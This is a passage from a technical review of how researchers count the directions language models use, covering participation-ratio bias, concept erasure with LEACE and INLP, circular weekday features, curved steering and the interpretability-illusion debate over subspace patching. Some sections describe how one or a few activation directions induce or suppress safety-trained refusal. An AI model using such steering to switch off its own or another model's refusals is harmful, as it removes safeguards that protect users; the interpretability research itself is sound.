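The rule assumes that the true value is large, that all inputs produce activations of similar length, and that all neurons respond about equally strongly overall. Uneven lengths make the bias worse. If half of the 200 inputs produced almost no response and the other half responded equally, the sample would act like one of 100 inputs, and a true value of 100 would be measured as 50. The inputs must also be independent. Ten thousand tokens from 100 documents provide fewer independent inputs than ten thousand tokens from separate documents, because tokens in the same document share a topic and a style.

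### A corrected estimator

The derivation suggests leaving out the self-pairs to correct the bias. Chun and colleagues write the numerator and denominator of the participation ratio as averages over combinations of inputs and neurons, then drop every combination that repeats an input or neuron where the formula calls for different ones. This removes the bias from the numerator and the denominator separately. Dividing one by the other introduces a small new bias, which is usually negligible compared with the original.

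They first tested the corrected estimator on artificial data with 50 true dimensions and added noise. Its estimates were close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, while the ordinary estimate was much too low for small samples. They also tested it on four sets of brain recordings, from the visual areas of mice, monkeys and humans. Their true dimensionality is unknown, so the only possible test was whether the estimate stayed the same as data were discarded. The corrected estimate was the most stable in every set.

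The language model test used a base version of Llama 3 and 483 sentences, each in nine languages. Chun and colleagues recorded the 4,096-dimensional activation at the last token of each sentence and computed the dimensionality separately for each language. They then repeated the calculation with fewer sentences. Correcting only for the number of inputs worked as well as the full correction, as we expect when every coordinate is available.

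With only a tenth of the sentences, or about 48 per language, the ordinary estimate was far too low at every layer. It can't exceed 47 for a sample of 48. It still showed the overall rise toward the middle of the network and the fall after it, but it missed finer changes that the corrected estimate revealed. A biased estimate can therefore be good enough for comparing layers on the same prompts, but not for counting directions.

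Oskin found the opposite pattern in small transformers. Correcting for sample size is unlikely to resolve the disagreement, because the uncorrected estimate had the same overall pattern. The studies used different models and texts, and they may also have treated extreme activations differently.

Chun and colleagues also adapted the estimator to measure dimensionality within small neighborhoods. On noisy artificial data, it recovered the true local dimension, while TwoNN's estimates were far too high.

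### Very large coordinates

Just one of the unusually large coordinates in a transformer's residual stream can almost entirely determine the participation ratio. Suppose a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, and all but one have a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of the remaining coordinate | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 30 | 31 | about 1,470 |
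| 64 | 4.0 | 128 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 20 |

The other 4,095 coordinates are the same in every row. Effective rank is less sensitive to the large coordinate, but it also falls by a factor of 200 in the last row.

The coordinate doesn't have to be large for every token. If it is 640 for one token in a hundred and 0 for the others, its standard deviation is about 64. Such rare tokens also reduce the effective sample size, because a few inputs contribute most of the total squared length.

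One precaution is to report the measure with and without the largest coordinates. Another is to rescale every coordinate to a variance of 1, but then the result depends on the choice of axes, which is mostly arbitrary in the residual stream. Neither adjustment shows whether the model uses the large coordinates. If it does, the measure describes the model less well without them.

### Centering and the choice of text

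A large constant value in the activations doesn't affect measured dimensionality if the data are centered, but researchers sometimes skip centering. Suppose the activations have a variance of 1 along each of 100 directions, and all share a constant offset of length 10 in another direction. The participation ratio is 100 with centering. Without it, the offset adds an eigenvalue of 100, and the ratio drops to about 4.

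There are also two ways to center the data. Subtracting each neuron's average over all inputs, as the covariance matrix requires, leaves the variation caused by the inputs. Subtracting each input's average over all neurons removes a different part of the data and generally gives a different dimensionality. Chun and colleagues recommend subtracting each neuron's average for questions about how a network represents its inputs.

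Centering doesn't help if the offset differs between groups of inputs. Suppose half the activations in the example come from French text and have an offset of +10, while the other half come from English text and have an offset of −10. The average offset is 0, so centering changes nothing, and the participation ratio is again about 4, even though it is 100 within each language. Dahmen and colleagues found a similar effect in mice, whose brains switched between states during a session. The average covariance between neurons was much higher over the whole session than within a single state, and higher covariance lowers the participation ratio.

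Dimensionality also depends on the content of the inputs. *Dimensionality, information and learning in prefrontal cortex* (2020) reports that dimensionality in the visual cortex is highest when the animal sees white noise, and that striped patterns and natural films produce activity within a subset of the same dimensions. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, found that activity had more dimensions between stimuli than in response to them. Language models may behave differently. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of their texts, the peak in intrinsic dimension disappeared. They used a different measure, but their result is a reason not to assume that random text reveals all the dimensions a model can use.

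Chun and colleagues, inspired by the work of Stringer and colleagues, developed a technique for noisy brain recordings that might help researchers separate a single concept from everything else in their prompts. The experimenter presents each stimulus twice and multiplies the response from one trial by the response from the other, so that noise that is independent between the trials averages out. Repeating a prompt to a language model wouldn't help, because the model produces the same activation each time it processes the same text. But a researcher could express each value of a concept in two unrelated wordings and treat the wording as the noise. This would work only to the extent that the effects of the two wordings are independent and average to zero, and it would still require many values of the concept.

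## How many directions one concept or behavior takes up

The measures so far describe everything that varies in a layer, but an auditor wants a number for one concept or behavior. When researchers say that a concept takes up *k* directions, they may mean any of four counts:

- the span, which is the number of directions along which the concept's examples vary
- the erasure count, which is the smallest number of directions a researcher must remove before no linear probe can read the concept
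- the control count, which is the smallest number of directions that suffices to control the concept or behavior
- the number of alternatives, which is how many different directions each work alone

In the earlier example of French text, suppose the detectors for function words, place names and accented letters are three independent coordinates of a layer. Each averages 0 in English text and 1 in French text, and the model continues in French if their sum passes a threshold. French examples vary along three directions, so the span is 3. The averages for the two languages differ only along (1, 1, 1), and removing that one direction is enough to erase the label. Adding it is enough to make the model write French, so the control count is also 1. But raising any one coordinate far enough would also work, so there are at least three alternatives.

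The span includes whatever else differs among the examples, such as the background and lighting in photographs of dogs. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a yes-or-no label on a data set, and its geometry as the region that the positive examples occupy. They approximated each region with a cone around the examples' average direction, cut off at the shortest and longest activations. Shapes fitted to 50 examples of a concept contained about 94% of new examples. For objects in photographs, however, the shapes contained nearly as many photographs without the object as with it. On average, 50% to 55% of the test images inside a shape contained the object, compared with 50% of all test images. The shapes are loose because each extends to its most distant example, but any measure of span has a similar problem.

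### Linear erasure

Erasure seems to avoid this problem because it targets only what separates examples with the concept from examples without it. Researchers use it to remove information such as gender from a representation or to test whether a model relies on a concept.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. A linear readout is a weighted sum of activations, so its average over a class depends only on the class's average activation. If the classes have the same average activation, every linear readout therefore has the same average in each class. The usual loss functions are convex, so variation around that average can only raise the expected loss, and a constant does at least as well. If the average activations differ, a probe can use the difference to lower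 its loss.

A label with two values has only two class averages, which differ by a single vector, so removing that one direction makes them equal. This is true whether the network stores the concept in one neuron, in 300 independent detectors or along a curve. The number of directions that must be removed to erase a two-valued concept therefore doesn't show how the network represents it.

The count can even be 0. In the earlier example of four berries, one neuron responds to color and another to shape. Suppose a label puts the red round and blue long berries in one group and the other two in a second group. Both groups average (0, 0) on these neurons, so linear erasure has nothing to remove, even though the two neurons together determine the label.

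A label with *k* values needs at most *k* − 1 directions, because the *k* average activations, one for each value, lie in a space of at most *k* − 1 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from BERT, an early language model with 768-dimensional activations. The rank of the activations fell by 17, the maximum for 18 tags. A label could need fewer directions. For example, two would be enough for the seven weekdays if their averages lay exactly on a circle. With real data, small deviations usually push the count to its maximum, just as noise makes the ordinary rank of a layer nearly useless.

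A concept that can be erased by removing only a few directions can still be important to the model. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions at each layer left the error at 0.69.

### Why an older method removed so many directions

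*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a popular method before LEACE. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the label, removes the direction it uses, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from word embeddings, and concluded that "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace. In the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 directions, nearly half of the space, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common label.

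A classifier's direction usually differs from δ, the difference between the class averages. Suppose δ = (2, 2) for two classes. Within each class, the first coordinate has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 4, and they are uncorrelated. The second coordinate is noisier, so a good classifier relies on it less. If the classes are normally distributed, the best linear classifier divides each coordinate's difference by its variance. This gives (2, 0.5), which points in the same direction as *w* = (4, 1).

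Removing this direction leaves averages that differ by (−0.35, 1.41), about half the original distance. The next classifier uses that difference, and removing its direction removes the second of the two dimensions, so nothing is left. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead would have made the averages equal in one round and kept the other dimension.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, tested this shortcut on the same gender data. They needed only one projection, along the difference in averages, while INLP needed 10 to 15. They explain that INLP's classifiers choose a direction mainly from the points near the boundary between the classes, so it can differ from the direction between the averages. INLP had seemed better on some tests of the remaining embeddings, but they got the same improvements by adding random projections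 to their own method. Most of the "gender directions" that INLP removed therefore probably had little to do with gender.

LEACE also removes one direction for a two-valued label, but changes the activations as little as possible. If μ is the average activation, it replaces each activation *x* with

*x* − δ × (*w* · (*x* − μ)) / (*w* · δ)

The classifier's direction *w* determines how much to subtract, and δ determines the direction of the subtraction. The probe used to read a concept differs in the same way from the direction used to write it.

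Removing too many directions can also distort conclusions about where a model uses a concept. In BERT, erasing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE. Neither method removes all information about a concept. A small nonlinear network could still recover gender from the word embeddings with 85.0% accuracy after INLP and 81.6% after the single projection.

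### How pooling examples changes the erasure count

Linear erasure is guaranteed over the whole pool of examples, but not necessarily within each subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues noted that after gender is erased from a set of biographies, a classifier might still recover it among the nurses alone.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a medical version of this problem in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Hospitals may want to share numerical representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, without revealing which patients have chest tubes. But the two are strongly associated, because doctors use chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs.

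Suppose the representation has two coordinates, one for the diagnosis and one for the tube, each 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. Suppose also that 80% of patients with a tube have the diagnosis, and 20% of patients without one do. The average representation is then (0.8, 1) with a tube and (0.2, 0) without, so the difference is δ = (0.6, 1). Removing this direction leaves one coordinate, the diagnosis minus 0.6 times the tube.

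| Diagnosis | Tube | Remaining coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | −0.6 |
| No | No | 0 |

This coordinate averages 0.2 both for patients with a tube and for those without one, so the erasure has worked. But among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube always score 0.6 lower than those without, so a probe can identify them perfectly.

Erasing the label within each diagnosis group means removing a different direction, (0, 1). This preserves the diagnosis and whatever it implies about tubes. Meeting both requirements requires removing two directions, which also erases the diagnosis. He and colleagues proved that whenever the label and the task are associated, no representation can satisfy both requirements and still carry linear information about the task. In their experiments on real X-rays, chest tubes remained detectable within diagnosis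 groups after LEACE.

The same label on the same activations can therefore have an erasure count of 1 or 2, depending on how the researcher pools the examples.

### Features that can't be split into single directions

Another way to count directions is to ask whether a concept's values need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a feature for places, while a feature for dog breeds might have a separate direction for each breed, with only one active at a time. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

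Real data rarely fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores for a feature in a plane. The separability index is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other, across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. A circle meets both conditions because, at any rotation, knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to two values, and no narrow band contains most of the points.

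To find candidates, they grouped SAE features with similar directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle. These groups ranked among the top 28 of 1,000 on the two scores combined. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal directions, while the first tracked how strongly the feature was active. The full shape is therefore closer to a cone, and it spans three directions, although two are enough to identify the day.

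Engels and colleagues then tested whether larger models use the circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they found the plane containing the circle, moved the activation to the point for a different day, and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that word. Two directions were therefore nearly enough to control the answer, though the prompts all followed one template and ordinary text might require more directions.

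Finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model uses it. GPT-2 has the weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Engels and colleagues also found few other interpretable features of this kind, and they don't know whether few exist or their method missed some.

### Steering along curves

A straight line between two points on a circle leaves the circle. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested how leaving the curve in this way affects the answers of Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages. At layer 28 of 32, they averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps,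 either along the curve or in a straight line.

Along the curve, the model's most likely answer changed in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbors, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how much the output probabilities differed from those the model produces without steering.

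| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight line deviated about 2.8 times as far on average. Gupta and Shenk had found almost no difference for time horizons using a more lenient test.

The number of dimensions used in steering along a curve can be counted in two ways. The researcher adjusts only the position along the curve, so its intrinsic dimension is one. But Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curves in a space of 64 principal directions, and a curve can bend through many of them, which gives it a higher linear dimension.

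Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question whether the points between two weekdays mean anything. They steered around the weekday circle at layer 2 of the same model, and the output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave smoother changes. Gupta and colleagues had expected this difference because they think early layers represent the day itself and late layers represent the model's prediction. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues found may therefore reflect the model's output more than how it represents weekdays.

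If the circle represented time continuously, late on Monday would lie partway to Tuesday. Engels and colleagues had seen shifts in that direction. Gupta and colleagues did too, but their shifts for clock times were at most 6.3°, while neighboring days were 44° to 60° apart. Adding words unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, whereas steering outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. They also found no activations between the days in tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages.

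Weekdays therefore look more like seven separate states than positions on a continuous curve, though two directions are still enough to tell them apart. Researchers draw the one-dimensional curve by connecting seven points, and fitting it doesn't show that the model represents anything between them.

There is less evidence for curves in broader behavioral traits. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) steered two small language models along curved paths and often got better results than with straight ones, for traits such as power-seeking and enthusiasm. They attribute the difference to curvature, which they measure by dividing the length of the shortest path along a learned surface by a straight-line distance. But the path length is in the units of the activations, while the straight-line distance is between compressed versions of the activations. If the compression halved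 every distance, the ratio would be 2 even on a flat surface. Their tests on artificial data are more convincing because they could set the curvature themselves. In those tests, curved steering was consistently better only when curvature was high.

### Steering dimensionality

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, give the control count a precise definition. Steering dimensionality is the smallest number of directions that suffices to control a behavior reliably. Let *S*(*k*) be the share of responses that change as intended and remain coherent when the researcher uses *k* directions. Wang and colleagues compute this score separately for inducing the behavior and for suppressing it. A behavior has steering dimensionality *t* if both scores meet two conditions:

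- Up to *t* directions, adding another never makes control worse: *S*(*k* + 1) ≥ *S*(*k*) for *k* < *t*.
- Beyond *t* directions, adding more makes little difference: *S*(*k*) ≈ *S*(*t*) for *k* ≥ *t*.

These conditions aren't sufficient. If no number of directions had any effect, *S*(*k*) would stay near 0 and meet both of them. The word "reliably" in the definition rules out this case by requiring *S*(*t*) to be high, though how high is a matter of judgment.

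Wang and colleagues tested one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Refusal triggered by safety training had a steering dimensionality of 1. For refusal in general contexts, such as following an instruction to decline every request, even five directions weren't enough.

The true count in the second result could still be five or fewer, because Wang and colleagues built their sets of directions with three standard methods, and a different method might find five that work. They also defined safety-triggered refusal using examples with different requests, but general refusal using examples with the same requests and different responses. Some of the gap between one direction and more than five may come from this difference in examples instead of from the model.

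Other behaviors seem to need many more directions. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, gave Llama-3-8B prompts in which a few examples demonstrate a relation that the model must apply to a new case. They corrupted the examples so that the relation was no longer consistent, which lowered accuracy. Restoring the original activations in 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring them in all the other dimensions recovered none. About 70 directions were therefore enough to recover most of the lost accuracy, though fewer might do nearly as well. The count is probably high partly because the directions had to distinguish between the several relations that the prompts covered.

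### Several directions with one effect

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and all the directions they sampled in these cones controlled refusal. Wang and colleagues also found several distinct directions that each controlled safety-triggered refusal. This is compatible with a steering dimensionality of 1, because many different directions can control a behavior that depends on a single number.

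If a behavior depends only on how far the activation lies along one direction *u*, adding any vector that overlaps with *u* has some effect. We can choose five perpendicular directions that each have an overlap of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with *u*. Each works alone if the researcher adds about 2.2 times as much of it as they would of *u*, and so does any combination of the five with positive weights. These combinations form a five-dimensional cone of effective directions, even though the behavior is one-dimensional. This argument applies only to adding vectors, so it may not fully explain the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

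Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern across 11 categories of refusal, which ranged from harmful requests to questions with missing information. Each category gave a different direction. The cosine between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Yet adding any of them raised the refusal rate in much the same way, for harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The choice of direction changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for more information.

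One simple explanation is that each direction combines a shared part, which determines whether the model refuses, with an individual part, which affects the style. If the two parts were perpendicular and equally long, and the individual parts were perpendicular to one another, the cosine between any two directions would be 0.5. The 11 directions would then have a participation ratio of about 3.1 without centering and 10 with it. Centering subtracts the average, which would remove the shared part, so the centered spectrum would cover ten directions of style and omit the only direction that determines whether the model refuses.

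The number of directions needed to control a behavior also depends on how finely we define the behavior. One direction may be enough to make the model refuse, but choosing among 11 styles of refusal may take ten more.

### The role of examples in premise 1

A concept has no set number of directions until a researcher specifies the examples that define it, although Premise 1 treats this number as a property of the concept itself. For example, "French" has a span of 3 when function words, place names and accented letters vary independently, but a span of 1 in sentences that differ only in their place names. An erasure count also depends on the number of labels and on how the researcher pools the examples.

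A weaker version of premise 1 is defensible. A spectral measure estimates how many directions a fixed set of examples spans. This number equals the control count only if the examples differ in nothing but the concept and the model uses every direction along which they vary (premise 2).

An auditor who wants to rank behaviors by dimensionality therefore has to define them all with the same kind of contrast and the same number of values. Otherwise, a behavior defined by two contrasting prompts could appear simpler than one defined by 20 varied responses, even if the model represents both in the same number of directions. Consistent definitions would make the ranking fair, but it would still rank behaviors by span, and an auditor who plans to steer needs the control count. In the refusal example, the span was 10 and the control count was 1.

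## Directions that vary and directions the model uses

Premise 2 is that the directions a measure counts are the ones the model uses. A model uses a direction only if the activations vary along it and this variation affects the output. A spectrum shows only whether the activations vary.

Suppose a layer has three coordinates that vary independently, and the model's output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃.

| Coordinate | Variance | Weight in the output | Variance it adds to the output |
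|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| *h*₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| *h*₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nearly all the variance lies along *h*₁, so the participation ratio is 1.02. But *h*₁ doesn't affect the output, so deleting it would remove 99% of the variance without changing any output, while keeping only *h*₁ would make the output the same for every input. The output is most sensitive to *h*₂, which never varies. Only *h*₃, with 1% of the variance, both varies and affects the output. The participation ratio gives the right number of directions here, but it counts *h*₁ instead of *h*₃.

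### Deleting the directions with the most variance

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of deletion on six language models in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, which mainly follows effective rank through the phases of pretraining. They removed the 10 or 50 principal directions with the most variance, or kept only those, and then tested the models on SciQ, a set of four-choice science exam questions.

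| Model | Original accuracy | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.835 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.866 | 0.855 | 0.859 | 0.232 | 0.324 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.884 | 0.880 | 0.873 | 0.219 | 0.317 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.906 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.954 | 0.199 | 0.326 |
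| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

Removing the top directions never changed accuracy by more than 0.011, and sometimes raised it. Keeping only those directions left accuracy near or below 0.25, the score expected from guessing.

The removals are the more informative half. OLMo-2-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions. If the variance along the *i*-th largest direction were proportional to 1/*i*, the top 50 directions would hold about half of the total variance, and the participation ratio would be about 48. The number of directions removed, 50, would then be close to the participation ratio, yet the model would answer just as well without them.

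However, SciQ may be a forgiving test because the model only has to compare four options. A direction that makes all four more likely by the same amount doesn't affect accuracy, even if it matters a lot for predicting ordinary text.

The other half of the experiment is harder to interpret, because any 50 directions out of thousands might be too few. Belrose and colleagues included a comparison with random directions when they erased part-of-speech information, but Li and colleagues report none. They call their analysis preliminary but conclude from it that language understanding requires the entire spectrum. The results support the narrower claim that the directions with the most variance are neither necessary nor sufficient for this task.

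### Causal dimensionality

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) proposes a measure based on the second condition, the output's response. The measure uses the Jacobian *J*, a table of derivatives with one row for each output and one column for each coordinate of the activation. The outputs are logits, the scores the model converts into next-token probabilities.

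A small step *v* in activation space changes the logits by *Jv*, and the squared length of that change is *v*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jv*. Averaging *J*ᵀ*J* over many inputs gives a square matrix with one row and column per coordinate. Its eigenvalues are average squared responses, just as the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are variances. Causal dimensionality is the effective rank of this matrix:

κ = effective rank of E[*J*ᵀ*J*]

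In the three-coordinate example, *J* is (0, 2, 1) for every input, so the matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue and κ is 1. Its eigenvector lies mostly along *h*₂, which never varies. So the spectrum points to *h*₁ and the Jacobian mostly to *h*₂, but the model uses only *h*₃.

Sarkar and Deka never compute the matrix itself. For their main model, Gemma-2-2B, they estimate that it would take about 2,300 backward passes (gradient calculations) per input. They estimate κ from SAEs instead:

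1. They run an SAE on layer 12 of the model, using 200 excerpts of general text.
2. They score each SAE feature by attribution patching, which multiplies the feature's activation by the gradient of a measure of output change. The product approximates the effect of switching the feature off, and one backward pass gives the scores for all features.
3. They count the features whose average score is above a threshold. They choose the threshold so that 2% of the features in the smallest SAE pass, and then keep it fixed.
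4. They repeat the count for wider SAEs, fit the curve κ(1 − *e*^(−*m*/τ)) to the results, where *m* is the number of features in the SAE, and take the level at which the curve flattens out as the estimate of κ.

The scores are a reasonable substitute for exact patching. On a sample of 1,000 features, the two had a rank correlation of 0.84. But the scores don't match the definition of κ, because they also depend on how active a feature is. A feature for *h*₂ would never fire, so it would score 0, even though the Jacobian gives that coordinate the most weight. In this respect, the estimate fits premise 2 better than the definition does.

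As SAE width increased 64-fold, the number of features that fire grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, while the number that pass the threshold grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. The curve fitted to the number that pass levels off at about 1,990, or 86% of the model's 2,304 dimensions. Sarkar and Deka conclude that the layer uses most of its dimensions on general text.

### Problems with the estimate

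The fit uses only the four widest SAEs, because the count falls before it rises. The last column below gives the fitted values.

| SAE features | Features above the threshold | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 | 37 |
| 32,768 | 240 | 73 |
| 65,536 | 171 | 143 |
| 131,072 | 532 | 275 |
| 262,144 | 488 | 512 |
| 524,288 | 763 | 892 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 | 1,385 |

The counts show no sign of leveling off, since the last doubling of the width nearly doubled the count. The limit of 1,990 therefore comes more from the choice of curve than from the data. The bootstrap interval runs from 545 to 5,130, but κ can't exceed 2,304, so it could be anywhere from about a quarter of the dimensions to all of them. Sarkar and Deka treat 1,990 as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

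Many features can share a few directions, so a count of features is also not a count of dimensions. In another family of SAEs, in which more features fire per token as the width grows, the count reached 28,801. Sarkar and Deka set that family aside as confounded, but the count also exceeded the number of dimensions when they replaced the smallest SAE's trained encoder with a random one. It rose from 328 to 3,040, although the language model was the same. In a test on artificial data, none of the SAEs recovered any of the 50 known causal directions.

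Feature splitting could explain the slow growth of the count more simply than a limit on causal directions. Wider SAEs often split a feature into finer ones that each fire less often, so each has a lower average score and may miss a fixed threshold. The growth also depends on that threshold. At the original threshold and stricter ones, the count grew by a factor of 3.1 to 4.4. At a threshold ten times lower than the original, it grew by a factor of 21.4, faster than the number of features that fire, and the result failed the robustness test that Sarkar and Deka had specified in advance.

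They also report a participation ratio of about 280, which measures how evenly the attribution scores are spread over SAE features. This ratio isn't computed from the eigenvalues of the Jacobian matrix, so 280 and 1,990 don't summarize the same spectrum.

Sarkar and Deka also argue that causal dimensionality does not grow with model size, since 328 features passed the threshold in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. But they set each model's threshold so that 2% of 16,384 features would pass, which is 328 in any model. They acknowledge this and rely instead on the similar distribution of scores in the two models. For example, 336 features in the smaller model pass the larger model's threshold. This is some evidence for the similarity, but it doesn't measure the dimensionality of either model.

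The most serious limitation for an auditor is that general text pools many tasks. If 40 tasks each used a different set of 50 directions, the average matrix could have 2,000 dimensions even though no task used more than 50. Sarkar and Deka checked their scores against a known circuit of 56 SAE features for subject-verb agreement in a small model. The top 5% of features by score included 55 of the 56 on prompts for that task, but recall was only 4% on general text.

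A direct estimate for one behavior might be computationally feasible. A researcher can multiply each logit by an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, add up the results, and take the gradient of the sum, which needs only one backward pass. The outer product of that gradient with itself equals *J*ᵀ*J* on average. By the finite-sample rule used for brain recordings, about 20,000 such gradients would measure a participation ratio of 2,000 to within 10%.

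### Patching through an unused pathway

Researchers can test premise 2 with an intervention called distributed alignment search (DAS). They take the component of an activation along one direction and copy it from one input's activation into another's. They train the direction until this copying changes the output as if the concept had changed.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a test can succeed on a direction the model doesn't use. The paper's simplest example is a network that copies its input *x*. Its hidden activation is (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is again 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The table shows the result of patching from the input 5 into the input 1.

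| Direction patched | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as the patch along *h*₃, although *h*₁ never affects the output and *h*₂ never varies. The two inputs differ along *h*₁, and patching along the diagonal turns part of that difference into a change in *h*₂. Makelov and colleagues call *h*₁ causally disconnected, *h*₂ dormant, and the apparent success an interpretability illusion.

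Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. The model represents whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train directions that transfer this position from one sentence to another, so that the model gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. They trained one direction in an MLP layer that contributes little to the task and another in the residual stream.

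| What they patched | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

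The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, while the residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect. MLP layers have large disconnected spaces where this problem can arise. This one has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of its activation space is disconnected. Makelov and colleagues still found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. In the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when the direction overfits a small data set.

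The result also helps explain why edits to a model's facts work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, as Hase and colleagues had found. For example, a small change to one MLP layer can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues showed that these edits are roughly equivalent to interventions on a single direction. They also showed that the interventions stop working without their disconnected part, so an edit can succeed by opening a new pathway.

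### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. If so, removing that part is not a fair test.

They demonstrate this with *h*₃, the direction (0, 0, 1), which carries the signal in the copying network. It is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so *h*₃ keeps 20% of its effect and would count as an illusion.

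This calculation leaves the second part at its original length, which is less than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again, but the same is true of the diagonal between *h*₁ and *h*₂. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, more than *h*₃ does. The test therefore can't identify the faithful direction in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues noted that the roles in their example are somewhat artificial, because rotating the hidden layer can exchange them. They think real models are different, since such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

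Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually contribute to a task, so one that removes nearly half of the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The objection is also weaker for Makelov and colleagues' experiments on facts, where patching a single direction did change the model's answers. Atticus Geiger is an author of both Wu and colleagues' reply and the conference version of the original paper.

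### Comparing a part with the whole

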